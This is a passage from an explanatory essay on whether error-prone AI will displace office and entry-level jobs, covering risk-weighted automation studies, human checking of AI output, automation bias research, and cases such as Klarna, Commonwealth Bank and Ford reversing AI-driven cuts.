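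AI can be insured, however. CSIS notes that most existing policies still cover it, and that the reinsurer Munich Re covers the performance of a mortgage-screening tool it has evaluated itself. But an office manager who enters a value for L is often guessing at a number that specialists decline to estimate.

### How much office work is low-stakes

If AI passes the test for nearly all office work, error costs will protect few office jobs, and if it passes for very little, the forecast of job losses is wrong. Measuring directly how much office work passes would require the dollar cost of a mistake in every kind of task, so researchers have used ratings instead.

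*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) is the most detailed attempt. It uses O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, which breaks 923 occupations down into 2,087 basic work activities, such as examining a crime scene for evidence. Four language models scored each activity from 0 to 3 for how feasible it is for AI to do, and from 1 to 5 for how bad a failure would be. A risk score of 1 means an easily fixed typo, 3 means losing a client, 4 means a lawsuit or a major safety incident, and 5 means a death, the loss of a licence or bankruptcy.

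Gao and Huang combined the two scores using a fixed table. An activity gets the full automation score of 1 only if AI can do it without other tools and the risk is 1 or 2. If the risk is 4, the automation score cannot exceed 0.3, however capable the AI is, and if the risk is 5, it is zero. For example, AI might draft a binding contract well, but that activity would still score only 0.3. Each task then takes the score of its least automatable activity, because a task with one dangerous step still needs a person. They then averaged the task scores in each occupation, giving more weight to the important tasks.

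Only 41 occupations, or 4.4%, scored 0.6 or more. Another 44.2% scored between 0.3 and 0.6, and 51.4% scored lower. Data scientists (0.71) and editors (0.70) scored highest, and typists, data-entry workers and receptionists scored nearly as high. Almost all the top occupations are office jobs, and no occupation scored close to 1. These scores suggest that much office work is low-stakes enough for AI to do, but that almost every office job includes something a company would hesitate to leave to AI alone.

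The study is weaker evidence than its precise numbers make it seem. Its conclusion that risk protects jobs is partly an assumption, because Gao and Huang chose the table that sets dangerous activities to zero. They also instructed the models to count "critical moral and legal final decisions" as technically infeasible, so stakes affect both scores. The 51.4% of occupations with low scores include dishwashers and cement masons, whose jobs are protected more by physical work than by the consequences of mistakes, so the figure doesn't estimate how much office work is high-stakes. It also isn't a share of workers, because an occupation with a few thousand people counts as much as one with millions.

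The scoring is another problem, because the four models were small ones from 2024 that could run on two consumer graphics cards, and they saw only a short description of each activity. A model that reads "prepare financial documents" has to guess whether a mistake would annoy a colleague or bankrupt a company. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) proposes giving the model outside evidence and survey data about each occupation before it scores anything.

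Gao and Huang checked the scores by asking 31 experts to rate 100 of the activities. The experts largely agreed with the models about what AI can do (a correlation of 0.88) but much less about risk (0.53 for managers and lawyers, 0.57 for technologists). On the activities the models disagreed about most, the managers and lawyers gave an average risk of 2.86, against the models' 2.51. Gao and Huang kept the models' lower scores, reasoning that their table already penalised risk. When they tried a more permissive table and a stricter one, the ranking of occupations barely changed but the scores rose and fell, so the ranking is safer to trust than the figure of 4.4%.

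Surveys of workers avoid the problem of asking language models to guess. According to Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, a web page that displays O*NET data, one survey item asks how serious the result would usually be if a worker made a mistake "that was not easily correctable". The average answer across 894 occupations is 3.03 out of 5. Another item asks how important it is to be exact or accurate, and its average is 4.17, according to Singulariki's *Importance of Being Exact or Accurate*. People in many jobs evidently think accuracy matters a great deal even though their mistakes do only moderate harm. An employer who asked staff whether their work required accuracy would therefore hear "yes" almost everywhere and learn little about which tasks to give to AI.

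The wording limits what the survey can show. The word "usually" discourages workers from considering rare disasters, and the question covers only mistakes that are hard to correct, not how common they are. A payroll clerk whose mistakes are nearly always easy to fix might still give a high score by imagining a rare mistake that is hard to fix.

Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) at the International Monetary Fund built this item into a wider index in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*. The index lowers a standard measure of AI exposure for occupations where society is likely to want a person in charge. Lawyers and telemarketers score about the same on the standard measure, but the index lowers lawyers' exposure much more. Clerical workers come out as the easiest to replace, which fits the idea that Amodei's forecast is most plausible for routine office jobs.

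But the consequence of error makes up only one eighteenth of the protection index. The rest comes from factors such as public speaking, working outdoors and years of training. Even the best-protected occupation, oral surgery, keeps 53% of its exposure after the adjustment. Pizzinelli and colleagues also expect the protection to weaken as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more.

Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compared 754 US occupations and found that those with more exposure to AI tend to have less dull, dirty and dangerous working conditions. Safe working conditions do not make a job's mistakes harmless, so this finding does not show that AI is heading for low-stakes work. For example, an air traffic controller faces no physical danger at work but can kill hundreds of people by making a mistake.

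### Errors that start in routine work

These measures all rate a job or activity by its own mistakes, but consequential decisions can depend on routine work. A clerk who types a patient's weight into a hospital record is doing data entry, but a doctor may use that number to calculate a dose. If AI does the typing and nobody checks it, an error can affect the dose even though a doctor still chooses it.

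The decision rule can account for this by adding the later harm to L. Suppose a wrong weight costs $20 to correct, but sometimes goes unnoticed and causes $50,000 in harm. With the costs and error rates of the invoice example, the AI stops being cheaper if more than about one wrong weight in 350 causes that harm. So a task that looks just like coding an invoice can fail the test because of how the number is used afterwards.

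Long chains of work make this worse. If ten steps depend on each other and a person gets each one right 98% of the time, about 18% of the results contain at least one mistake. At 95% per step, about 40% do, so a gap of three percentage points at each step becomes a gap of 22 points in the final results.

But an error in one step does not always carry through to the final result. People make errors too, so only the AI's extra mistakes count against it, and a pharmacist may question a strange dose whether a person or an AI typed the weight. AI can also correct itself along the way. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), language models completed a puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake. The system collected several answers at each step and accepted one only when it was far enough ahead of the others. Using a cheap model with this kind of voting cost less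 than a more expensive reasoning model would have, even if the expensive one never made a mistake.

Voting works when mistakes are scattered, because the wrong answers then disagree with one another. If a model makes the same mistake every time, voting fails, and the findings on correlated errors suggest that adding a second company's model would only partly help. The puzzle's rules also determine the correct next move. But if a handwritten form is misread and the wrong weight is typed in, that weight will win every vote, because the mistake is in what the model reads.

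The argument from error costs therefore still holds, but the objection means that less work is safely low-stakes. Gao and Huang's rule about the least automatable step accounts for dangerous steps only within a single task, so it misses a typist's mistake that affects a surgeon's decision. This may be one reason typists score 0.68. The surveys probably miss such effects too, since a clerk who rates the seriousness of a mistake may never learn what it affected.

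Many of the tasks in the entry-level jobs in Amodei's forecast are ones where a mistake can have serious consequences. A junior lawyer sorting documents can miss the one that would have decided the case, and a junior analyst can mistype a figure that a bank then uses to decide on a loan.

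## The case that jobs can go while people keep the final decision

Even where a mistake could do serious harm, an employer can have AI do the work and pay someone to check and sign the result. Amodei accepted this arrangement for the Pentagon's intelligence analysis and operational planning. A person still makes every final decision, but the work may take people far fewer hours. AI could therefore eliminate jobs while still being too unreliable to act alone.

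### The cost of a checker

To add checking to the decision rule, let v be the cost of having a person check one AI result. Let d be the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that the checker finds and corrects. The checker misses the rest, so the average case costs

a + v + eA(1 − d)L

In the discharge example, AI costs $1 per patient and is wrong 5% of the time, and a mistake costs $50,000. Suppose checking the AI's recommendation takes $30 of a doctor's time, while deciding from scratch takes $100.

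| Who decides | Total per case | Wrong decisions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | $1,100 | 20 |
| AI alone | $2,501 | 50 |
| AI, with a doctor who catches 80% of errors | $531 | 10 |
| AI, with a doctor who catches 50% of errors | $1,281 | 25 |

With an 80% catch rate, the cost per case and the number of wrong decisions both fall by half. But doctors' paid time per case falls by 70%, so three doctors can check the cases that ten used to decide. Their total hours hold steady only if the number of cases rises about 3.3 times.

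With a 50% catch rate, the saving disappears and the hospital would do better without the AI. The hospital breaks even at about 57%, but the rate must reach 60% for patients to be as safe as they were with the doctor alone. Between those rates, the hospital saves a little money while slightly more patients come to harm.

The formula leaves out the errors a checker would add by overruling correct recommendations, so in that respect it overstates the benefit of review.

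### Whether people catch AI's errors

Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

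If doctors caught discharge errors at those rates, the cost per case would be about $1,394 with very experienced checkers and $2,036 with inexperienced ones. Both figures are higher than the cost without AI. But the AI suggestions were simulated, and 30% of those after the first ten were wrong, so the figures do not apply directly to a working hospital.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, from August 2025, randomly assigned 44 doctors to see either error-free or flawed advice from a language model. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, so training alone did not prevent flawed advice from lowering their accuracy.

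In the other trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy. They gave 72 doctors who had been trained to use AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice on three of them. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its answer to each case. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The ratings came from three other language models, so they would be least useful when all the models make the same mistake, which Kim and colleagues found happens often.

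It also matters when the checker sees the AI's answer. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, doctors deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, had participants commit to an answer first. They then switched to wrong AI advice at rates of only 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Employers can't easily copy this design, because a doctor who decides before seeing the AI's answer saves no time.

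People also check AI's work less well when checking is harder. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI's help. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already liked AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its answer is difficult to verify, and that explanations from the AI do not reliably help.

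The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, but also four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by hurrying. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work close to their real jobs. An accountant who could lose their licence may catch far more errors than these experiments suggest, although the radiologists in the mammogram study were also specialists doing familiar work.

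Experts can also fail in the opposite direction. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) discusses an MIT study of a tool that read chest X-rays better than two thirds of radiologists. Giving radiologists the tool's predictions did not make them more accurate on average. They often overrode it when it was confident and followed it when it was unsure, an error that the formula leaves out.

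Some of these studies found catch rates above 57% and others found rates below it, and most of them concern medicine. An office manager who assumes that staff will catch four errors in five is therefore guessing, and the whole saving depends on that assumption.

### How much checking is worth paying for

So far the checking cost and the catch rate have been separate numbers, but a person who checks for longer usually finds more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects. If it takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), so each additional minute adds less than the one before.

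Checking is therefore not worthwhile when the AI's error rate, q, is below a threshold that Lijo calls q†. This threshold equals κ/(c − R), where κ is the average number of minutes needed to find an error, c is the number lost if the error is missed, and R is the number needed to repair it once found. Above q†, the best checking time is κ·ln(q/q†). In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it wastes ten hours, so q† is about 0.85%. The best checking time is then about 12 minutes for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time and less than a minute for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

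In both cases, about 0.85% of the results go out with an error. A sensible employer uses the better AI to reduce checking, so the work gets faster but no more accurate. Checking is therefore unlikely to become a secure occupation, because the hours shrink as the AI improves.

The same reasoning applies to hospital discharges. If $30 of a doctor's time catches 80% of errors and the catch rate follows Lijo's curve, the cheapest policy is to spend about $91 on the doctor's time per patient, which catches more than 99%. The doctor's hours then fall by only about 9%, because avoiding a $50,000 mistake justifies the extra checking. The curve is too optimistic, since it implies that anyone who looks long enough will find any error. But the result suggests that an employer who bears the full cost of mistakes will cut hours by far less than my 70% figure.

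An employer who bears little of that cost will cut more. If the hospital counts only the $333 per error from Zellinger and Thomson's lawsuit formula, its cheapest policy is to do no checking.

Lijo also shows how much checking has reduced the gains from real systems. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of office work, about 100 times faster than experts. When an expert reviewed every result and redid the failures, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, a saving of 11–28% in hours. Newer models fail less often, but if the expert still spent as long reviewing, even a model that never failed would have made the work at most 3.6 times as fast. That would cut hours by 72%, close to the saving in the discharge example.

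In Lijo's example, someone who believes the AI is ten times as accurate as it really is appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but actually loses more than 33 minutes once the extra mistakes are discovered. Proving that an AI is good enough to leave unchecked is also slow, since it would take 352 audited results in a row without an error.

### The pressure to stop checking

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will become the main limit on what AI can usefully do. They compare two costs for every task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

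w × t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time before anyone can tell whether the result was right, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds whether code compiles, whereas an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Experience lets an expert judge without waiting, but experts with more of it also charge more.

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage, and it checks the result when checking costs less than it is willing to spend on safety. Among tasks that are cheap to automate, Catalini and colleagues place those the firm can afford to check in a "Safe Industrial Zone" and those too expensive to check in a "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect the second zone to expand because computing power can grow much faster than human experience.

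In that zone, a firm compares the cost of checking with the losses it would bear itself. If customers or the public would bear most of the damage, the firm gains by using the AI unchecked, like the hospital that counts only lawsuits. Competitors that keep paying for checks then have higher costs. Catalini and colleagues measure the hidden damage by multiplying the amount of AI work by the share that nobody verifies and by how far the AI departs from what people wanted. If firms leave 40% of the work unverified and the AI goes wrong in a tenth of that, 4% of all AI output looks good but is worthless or harmful.

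Firms could use a second AI to check the first, and the price of checking would fall with the price of computing. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because two models trained on similar material miss similar errors.

Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure these costs in real firms. Part of its conclusion also follows from how they define verification. Once a machine can do a check, they count it as ordinary automated work, so the verification that remains is scarce and human by definition. Machines can do plenty of office checking, such as matching an invoice to a purchase order. Their warning is more persuasive for a business strategy, or for a medical decision whose results take months to appear.

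They also say that liability rules and insurance can help resist the pressure if they make firms pay for the damage, because firms will then spend more on checking.

### Checking only the doubtful cases

An employer can have people check only some of an AI's work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Scale AI, proposes a method for finding the cheapest review policy that meets a chosen standard.

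They first run an AI agent on a set of cases with known answers and record how confident it says it is in each. They then look for a confidence threshold. The employer accepts answers above it automatically and sends the others to a person. If c is the share accepted, a the agent's accuracy on those cases and h the reviewers' accuracy on the rest, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

c·a + (1 − c)·h

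They choose the threshold that sends the fewest cases to people while meeting the reliability target, then test it on cases they didn't use to choose it. The policy passes only if its reliability is above the target with 95% statistical confidence.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to when it was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence levels across all the audits, and no threshold reached the target without sending every case to a person.

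So an AI's effect on working hours depends on how many of its answers are right and whether it can identify the doubtful ones. The target matters even more. The arrangement saved most of the work when the target was nine percentage points lower, but at 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of the cases.

No person reviewed any cases in this experiment. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which caps the reliability of any policy at 90%. Real reviewers might do worse, because they would get the cases the AI found hardest. Sonnet 5's policy would still pass if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's would need about 81%. The 76% standard is also low for medicine, since it allows nearly a quarter of the audits to be wrong.

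### The argument that the remaining work becomes more valuable

Some economists draw the opposite conclusion about jobs. They argue that if AI does most of a job and a person must do the rest, the person's work becomes more valuable because it limits how much gets done.

The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a product needs many steps and each must go well, its value depends on the qualities of the steps multiplied together. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks. If a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

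An analyst who splits the week between research and writing, and does each to a quality of 1, produces reports worth 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over the research, the analyst can write all week, and in this model the quality of the writing doubles. The reports are then worth more than before as long as the AI's research is more than half as good as the analyst's was. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, calls this the "focus effect". Even mediocre AI can therefore make a worker more productive, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that wages can rise while exposure to AI grows. But they assume that quality rises in proportion to time, which is doubtful for much office work, since a second day spent on a two-page memo rarely makes it twice as good.

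Weak-link models apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers can invert a matrix instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up greatly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such steps. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that machine productivity on individual tasks has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity. The gains from past automation have therefore come mainly from moving work from people to machines.

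In May 2026, Amodei combined Amdahl's law with the Jevons paradox. Amdahl's law explains why a person remains necessary. If checking takes 30% of the original time, the work can go at most 3.3 times as fast, however fast the AI is. The Jevons paradox is supposed to explain why that person stays employed, since people buy more of a service when its price falls. As Lichtenberg explains it, a lawyer who becomes ten times as productive makes legal services cheaper, so more people hire lawyers.

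Under Amdahl's law, each case still needs some human work, but the number of people needed to do it depends on demand. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten and customers still want only ten a day, the firm needs one worker. If the price falls and customers buy more than 100 a day, it needs more than ten. Employment rises if the elasticity of demand is above 1, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises sales by more than 1%.

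Lawyers may meet that condition, since many people go without legal help because of its price. Hospital discharges probably don't. If a hospital stay costs $10,000 and AI saves $69 on the discharge decision, the price of the stay falls by less than 1%, and the number of people who need hospital care doesn't rise. Much office work, such as payroll and expense claims, is also a small part of the cost of something else, so making it cheaper creates little extra demand for it.

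Jobs are also harder to keep if the change is fast. If the hours per case fall by 70% over 20 years, demand has to grow about 6% a year to keep everyone's hours the same, but if the same fall takes three years, demand has to grow by almost 50% a year. Amodei raised this difficulty himself when he said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies. Lichtenberg points to cash machines, which did not eliminate bank tellers at once, although tellers' employment fell sharply over two decades. The problem is worse in the weak-link models, because if remaining bottlenecks delay the large gains in income, they also delay the new spending that is supposed to re-employ people.

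People may lose even a step where they are needed. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that a firm may give AI a step that people do better if AI already does the steps on either side. One reason may be that each handover between software and a person takes time. In the data they examined, AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the neighbouring ones, which fits this pattern.

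The number of tasks in a job also matters. Imas argues that a firm gains much more from automating the last task in a job than from automating one task of twenty, because it can stop paying the wage only when no tasks are left for the worker. People whose jobs combine many tasks may therefore become more valuable for years and then lose their jobs quite suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may automate several tasks at once even when the technology improves smoothly.

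The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book *Messy Jobs* that the links between tasks matter most. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) gives Garicano's favourite example, a bank's relationship manager, whose research on a client feeds directly into the meeting with that client, so the bank can't easily give the two tasks to different workers. Where a firm can separate the tasks, workers who did the automated one crowd into the remaining work, and wages there fall. The focus effect and this crowding can both occur, but only the focus effect helps the typical worker.

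### Why juniors go first, and who checks later

Entry-level jobs are the easiest for a firm to cut without giving up the final decision, because a senior already checks and signs what a junior drafts. More demand for legal services might be good for partners, as Lichtenberg observes, while first-year associates lose the document review they used to do.

Juniors can't simply become the checkers. The least experienced radiologists in the mammogram study caught fewer than half as many wrong suggestions as the most experienced. Autor and Manyika report that in law, too, novices struggle to spot AI's inaccuracies, and checking every suggestion methodically can use up all the time saved.

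But the experienced checkers learned by doing the work that AI is taking over. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop" and point to falling employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations as early evidence. In the simplest version of their model, the stock of experience grows with hands-on work and practice and shrinks at a constant rate as people forget or retire. It eventually settles at

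(hands-on work + practice) / rate of loss

If people do half as much hands-on work and nothing replaces it, their experience eventually halves too. Checking AI's work then costs twice as much at the same wage, so firms can't afford to check as much of it.

Experience in a profession would decline slowly enough for firms to ignore. If a profession loses 10% of its experience a year, it takes about seven years to fall halfway to the new, lower level. By then the firms that stopped hiring graduates would have saved money for years. Each firm can also hope to hire experts whom a competitor has trained, so none has much reason to pay for training on its own.

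Experienced people can also lose their skills. Autor and Manyika cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot handed control back to the crew. The plane could still fly, but the pilots had little recent practice flying by hand, and they stalled it. Catalini and colleagues describe another problem, the "Codifier's Curse", in which an expert's corrections to an AI's work can become training data for a model that depends less on the expert.

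Deliberate practice could replace some of what juniors used to learn on the job. Law students already argue mock trials, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI to generate realistic exercises that teach faster than routine work did. Someone would have to pay for this practice, whereas juniors' routine work used to cover part of the cost of their training.

How much the shortage matters depends on how long AI stays unreliable. If it surpasses experts at everything within a few years, as Amodei thinks possible, nobody will need the checkers that firms failed to train. If it remains capable but error-prone for another 15 years, firms will still need human checkers when the last generation that learned the work by doing it begins to retire.

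## The case that employers will replace people with AI that does worse work

Some critics expect unreliable AI to take jobs because an employer who escapes most of the consequences of mistakes may not much mind if AI does worse work than the person it replaces. If they are right, an AI can replace a professional just by seeming like a good deal to whoever sets the budget, and the argument that Amodei's two claims conflict fails at its first step.

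### Doctorow's reverse centaur

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and digital rights activist, makes the best-known version of this argument. He believes that AI cannot do most people's jobs but that salesmen can persuade employers it can. He explained his reasons in a December 2025 lecture, which he posted on his blog, Pluralistic, as *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*.

Automation researchers use "centaur" for a person assisted by a machine, such as someone driving a car, and "reverse centaur" for a person who assists a machine. Doctorow's example of a reverse centaur is an Amazon delivery driver whose van has cameras that track the driver's eyes and mouth, and who loses points for looking the wrong way. The driver is there because the van can't yet drive itself or carry a parcel to the door.

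Doctorow describes two ways a hospital could use AI to read X-rays. In the one he would welcome, a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays a day gets a second opinion from AI on each, looks again when the AI disagrees, and reads perhaps 98. The hospital spends more and finds more tumours. But he thinks investors are betting that the hospital will instead fire nine tenths of its radiologists and pay the AI company half of the $20 million a year it saves. The remaining radiologists approve the AI's diagnoses too fast to check them properly, and take the blame when a tumour is missed. Doctorow calls such a person an "accountability sink", a term he takes from the writer Dan Davies.

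He also explains why AI companies push this sale. Investors pay far more for shares in a company they expect to grow, but the largest technology companies already dominate their markets and need a new source of growth. Other firms' wage bills are big enough to provide one.

Parts of Doctorow's argument are weaker than the rest. He says AI can't do your job as though this were true of every job, but his main example is cancer diagnosis, where mistakes are unusually harmful. An AI that miscodes one invoice in twenty can still do a clerk's job well enough to save money. He also expects employers to prefer firing senior programmers because they are paid the most, but a firm that wants someone to check the AI has more reason to cut juniors. Daniel Miessler, in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, sees the reverse centaur as a stage on the way to full automation, with a delivery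 driver needed a little less each year until a robot delivers the parcel.

### When other people pay for the mistakes

Doctorow's hospital may be making an error or acting sensibly in its own interest. In the discharge example, the patient bears most of the $50,000 loss from a mistake. The table compares the average cost per patient for everyone combined with the cost for the hospital alone if it bears 10% or 1% of the loss.

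| Who decides | Cost to everyone | Cost to a hospital that bears 10% | Cost to a hospital that bears 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | $1,100 | $200 | $110 |
| AI, with a doctor who catches 80% of errors | $531 | $81 | $36 |
| AI, with a doctor who catches 50% of errors | $1,281 | $156 | $44 |
| AI alone | $2,501 | $251 | $26 |

A hospital that bears 1% of the loss will use the AI alone, even though this is the worst choice for everyone together. Compared with using the doctor, the hospital saves $84 per patient, while patients lose an average of $1,485 each. Having a good checker review the AI's decisions costs $30 per patient and prevents four wrong discharges in every 100, which avoids $2,000 of losses per patient. The hospital will still drop the review whenever its share of the loss is below 1.5%, because 1.5% of $2,000 is $30. Under the lawsuit formula that Zellinger and Thomson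 used, its share would be about 0.7%.

The third row is closer to Doctorow's reverse centaur, a doctor who has to check the AI's work too fast to catch more than half its errors. This arrangement is worse for everyone combined than the doctor working alone, but it saves a hospital that bears 10% of the loss $44 per patient. The hospital would choose it at any share below about 28%, unless a better checker or no checker were cheaper still.

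An accountability sink can also save an employer money without catching any errors. Suppose a hospital that bears 10% of the loss can pass nine tenths of its liability to a doctor who spends $2 worth of time signing each discharge without reading it. The hospital's cost with AI falls from $251 to $28 per patient, but just as many patients go home too early. Professional liability rules determine how far a hospital can do this.

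### So-so automation

A related idea in economics applies even if AI does slightly better or cheaper work than the people it replaces. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) separate the ways automation changes the demand for workers. Firms need fewer people for the tasks machines take over (the displacement effect), but automation also makes production cheaper, so firms expand and hire people for the tasks that remain (the productivity effect). New kinds of work can add to demand too. They argue that "brilliant" technologies threaten jobs less than "so-so" ones, which displace just as many people but save too little to create much work elsewhere.

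Suppose a firm employs 100 clerks at $50,000 a year each. If software to replace a clerk costs $48,000 a year, the firm saves $200,000. Even if it passes all of that on to customers, their extra spending pays for about four jobs at the same wage. If the software costs $5,000 per clerk, the firm saves $4.5 million, which could pay for 90 jobs.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to explain why US employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. They found that displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while productivity and new tasks had grown more slowly. Their evidence shows that so-so automation can hold back employment, but it predates modern language models, so it doesn't show that AI is an example.

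Acemoglu described so-so technologies more harshly to MIT Sloan, as ones that don't really improve productivity or cut costs. The example was Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant, which caused delays and breakdowns. Elon Musk later called it a mistake. A profit-seeking firm would not knowingly buy such a machine unless someone else suffered the consequences, as the patients do in the hospital example.

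Acemoglu's theory doesn't imply Amodei's forecast. In April 2026, he doubted that half of entry-level office jobs would disappear, according to MIT's *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn’t convinced by Anthropic CEO’s warning*.

### Companies that changed their minds

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the case critics cite most. In February 2024 it announced that its chatbot had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. About a year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. In *9 reasons AI isn’t going to take your job (yet)*, Marcus (2026), a psychologist and prominent AI sceptic, named AI layoffs that don't last the "Klarna Effect".

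The name doesn't fit Klarna very well. Fortune, which published the article, had to add a correction because Klarna had frozen hiring, not laid people off. Klarna brought back some human service but kept most of its reduction in staff. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) reported that its staff had fallen from more than 7,000 in 2022 to fewer than 3,000, and that Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030 as people left. AI may not explain all of the fall, because that count starts two years before the chatbot. By 2026 Klarna was crediting the chatbot with the work of 800 agents, more than it had claimed before its supposed retreat. In November 2026 it had 122 million active customers, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%*, and *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026) put its quarterly revenue at $1.01 billion, though its profit disappointed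 investors.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself more completely, withdrawing 45 job cuts in August 2025 because calls to its staff had risen after an AI system began answering the phones. Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), a Chinese article on companies that regretted AI layoffs, includes the case.

Ford is a less clear example than the headlines suggest. In June 2026 it said that its AI tools for quality control had not worked as well as it expected, and that it had put 350 veteran engineers on the problem. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) describes this as rehiring people Ford had let go. *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (SmarterArticles, 2026) says Ford hired, promoted or brought back the engineers over three years, and only some were former employees. The results were good. Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality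 for the first time in sixteen years, and its chief executive credited the change with saving hundreds of millions of dollars in warranty and recall costs. Ford still uses AI in quality control alongside the engineers.

Nobody knows how common such reversals are. *What to consider if a company … wants you back* (Bussewitz, 2026) quotes Lucy Beaumont of the testing company SHL, who says firms often reverse the cuts quietly because shareholders liked them. But firms whose AI works well enough have no reversal to report either, so we can't tell from news stories.

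Careerminds, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, surveyed 600 human-resources staff who had taken part in layoffs, according to Huxiu. Among firms that had cut jobs because of AI, 54.6% found the cuts weren't worth it because the AI needed more supervision than expected, and over half began rehiring within six months. However, only 35.6% had refilled more than half of the lost posts. Some people also came back on worse terms. Huxiu mentions one worker who was rehired after six weeks for 40% less pay, and says Klarna's new service jobs resemble those of ride-hailing drivers.

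SHL's own survey is harder to believe. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes it as an online poll of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. Among the Americans, 19.1% said an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. Applied to the whole American workforce, that would be about 30 million people. Employers have publicly attributed only 214,218 job cuts to AI since 2023, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Challenger's count misses many cuts, but hardly enough to explain a hundredfold difference, so many respondents probably interpreted being replaced by AI more loosely than losing a job to it.

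### Cuts made before the AI works

Employers can also cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. Syndio, which makes software for pay decisions, laid off staff in May 2026 to become leaner for the AI era. Its chief executive assumed that the rest would stay because jobs were scarce. But some of the people the company most wanted to keep resigned, and by August it was rehiring people, including a labour economist it had dismissed. Meta also cut staff in May 2026, and at one point considered shrinking some teams by up to 60%. It then called off another round planned for November. Karaca (2026) reports in *Şirketlerin "insansız çalışma" hayali duvara çarptı* that AI had not delivered the efficiency Meta expected.

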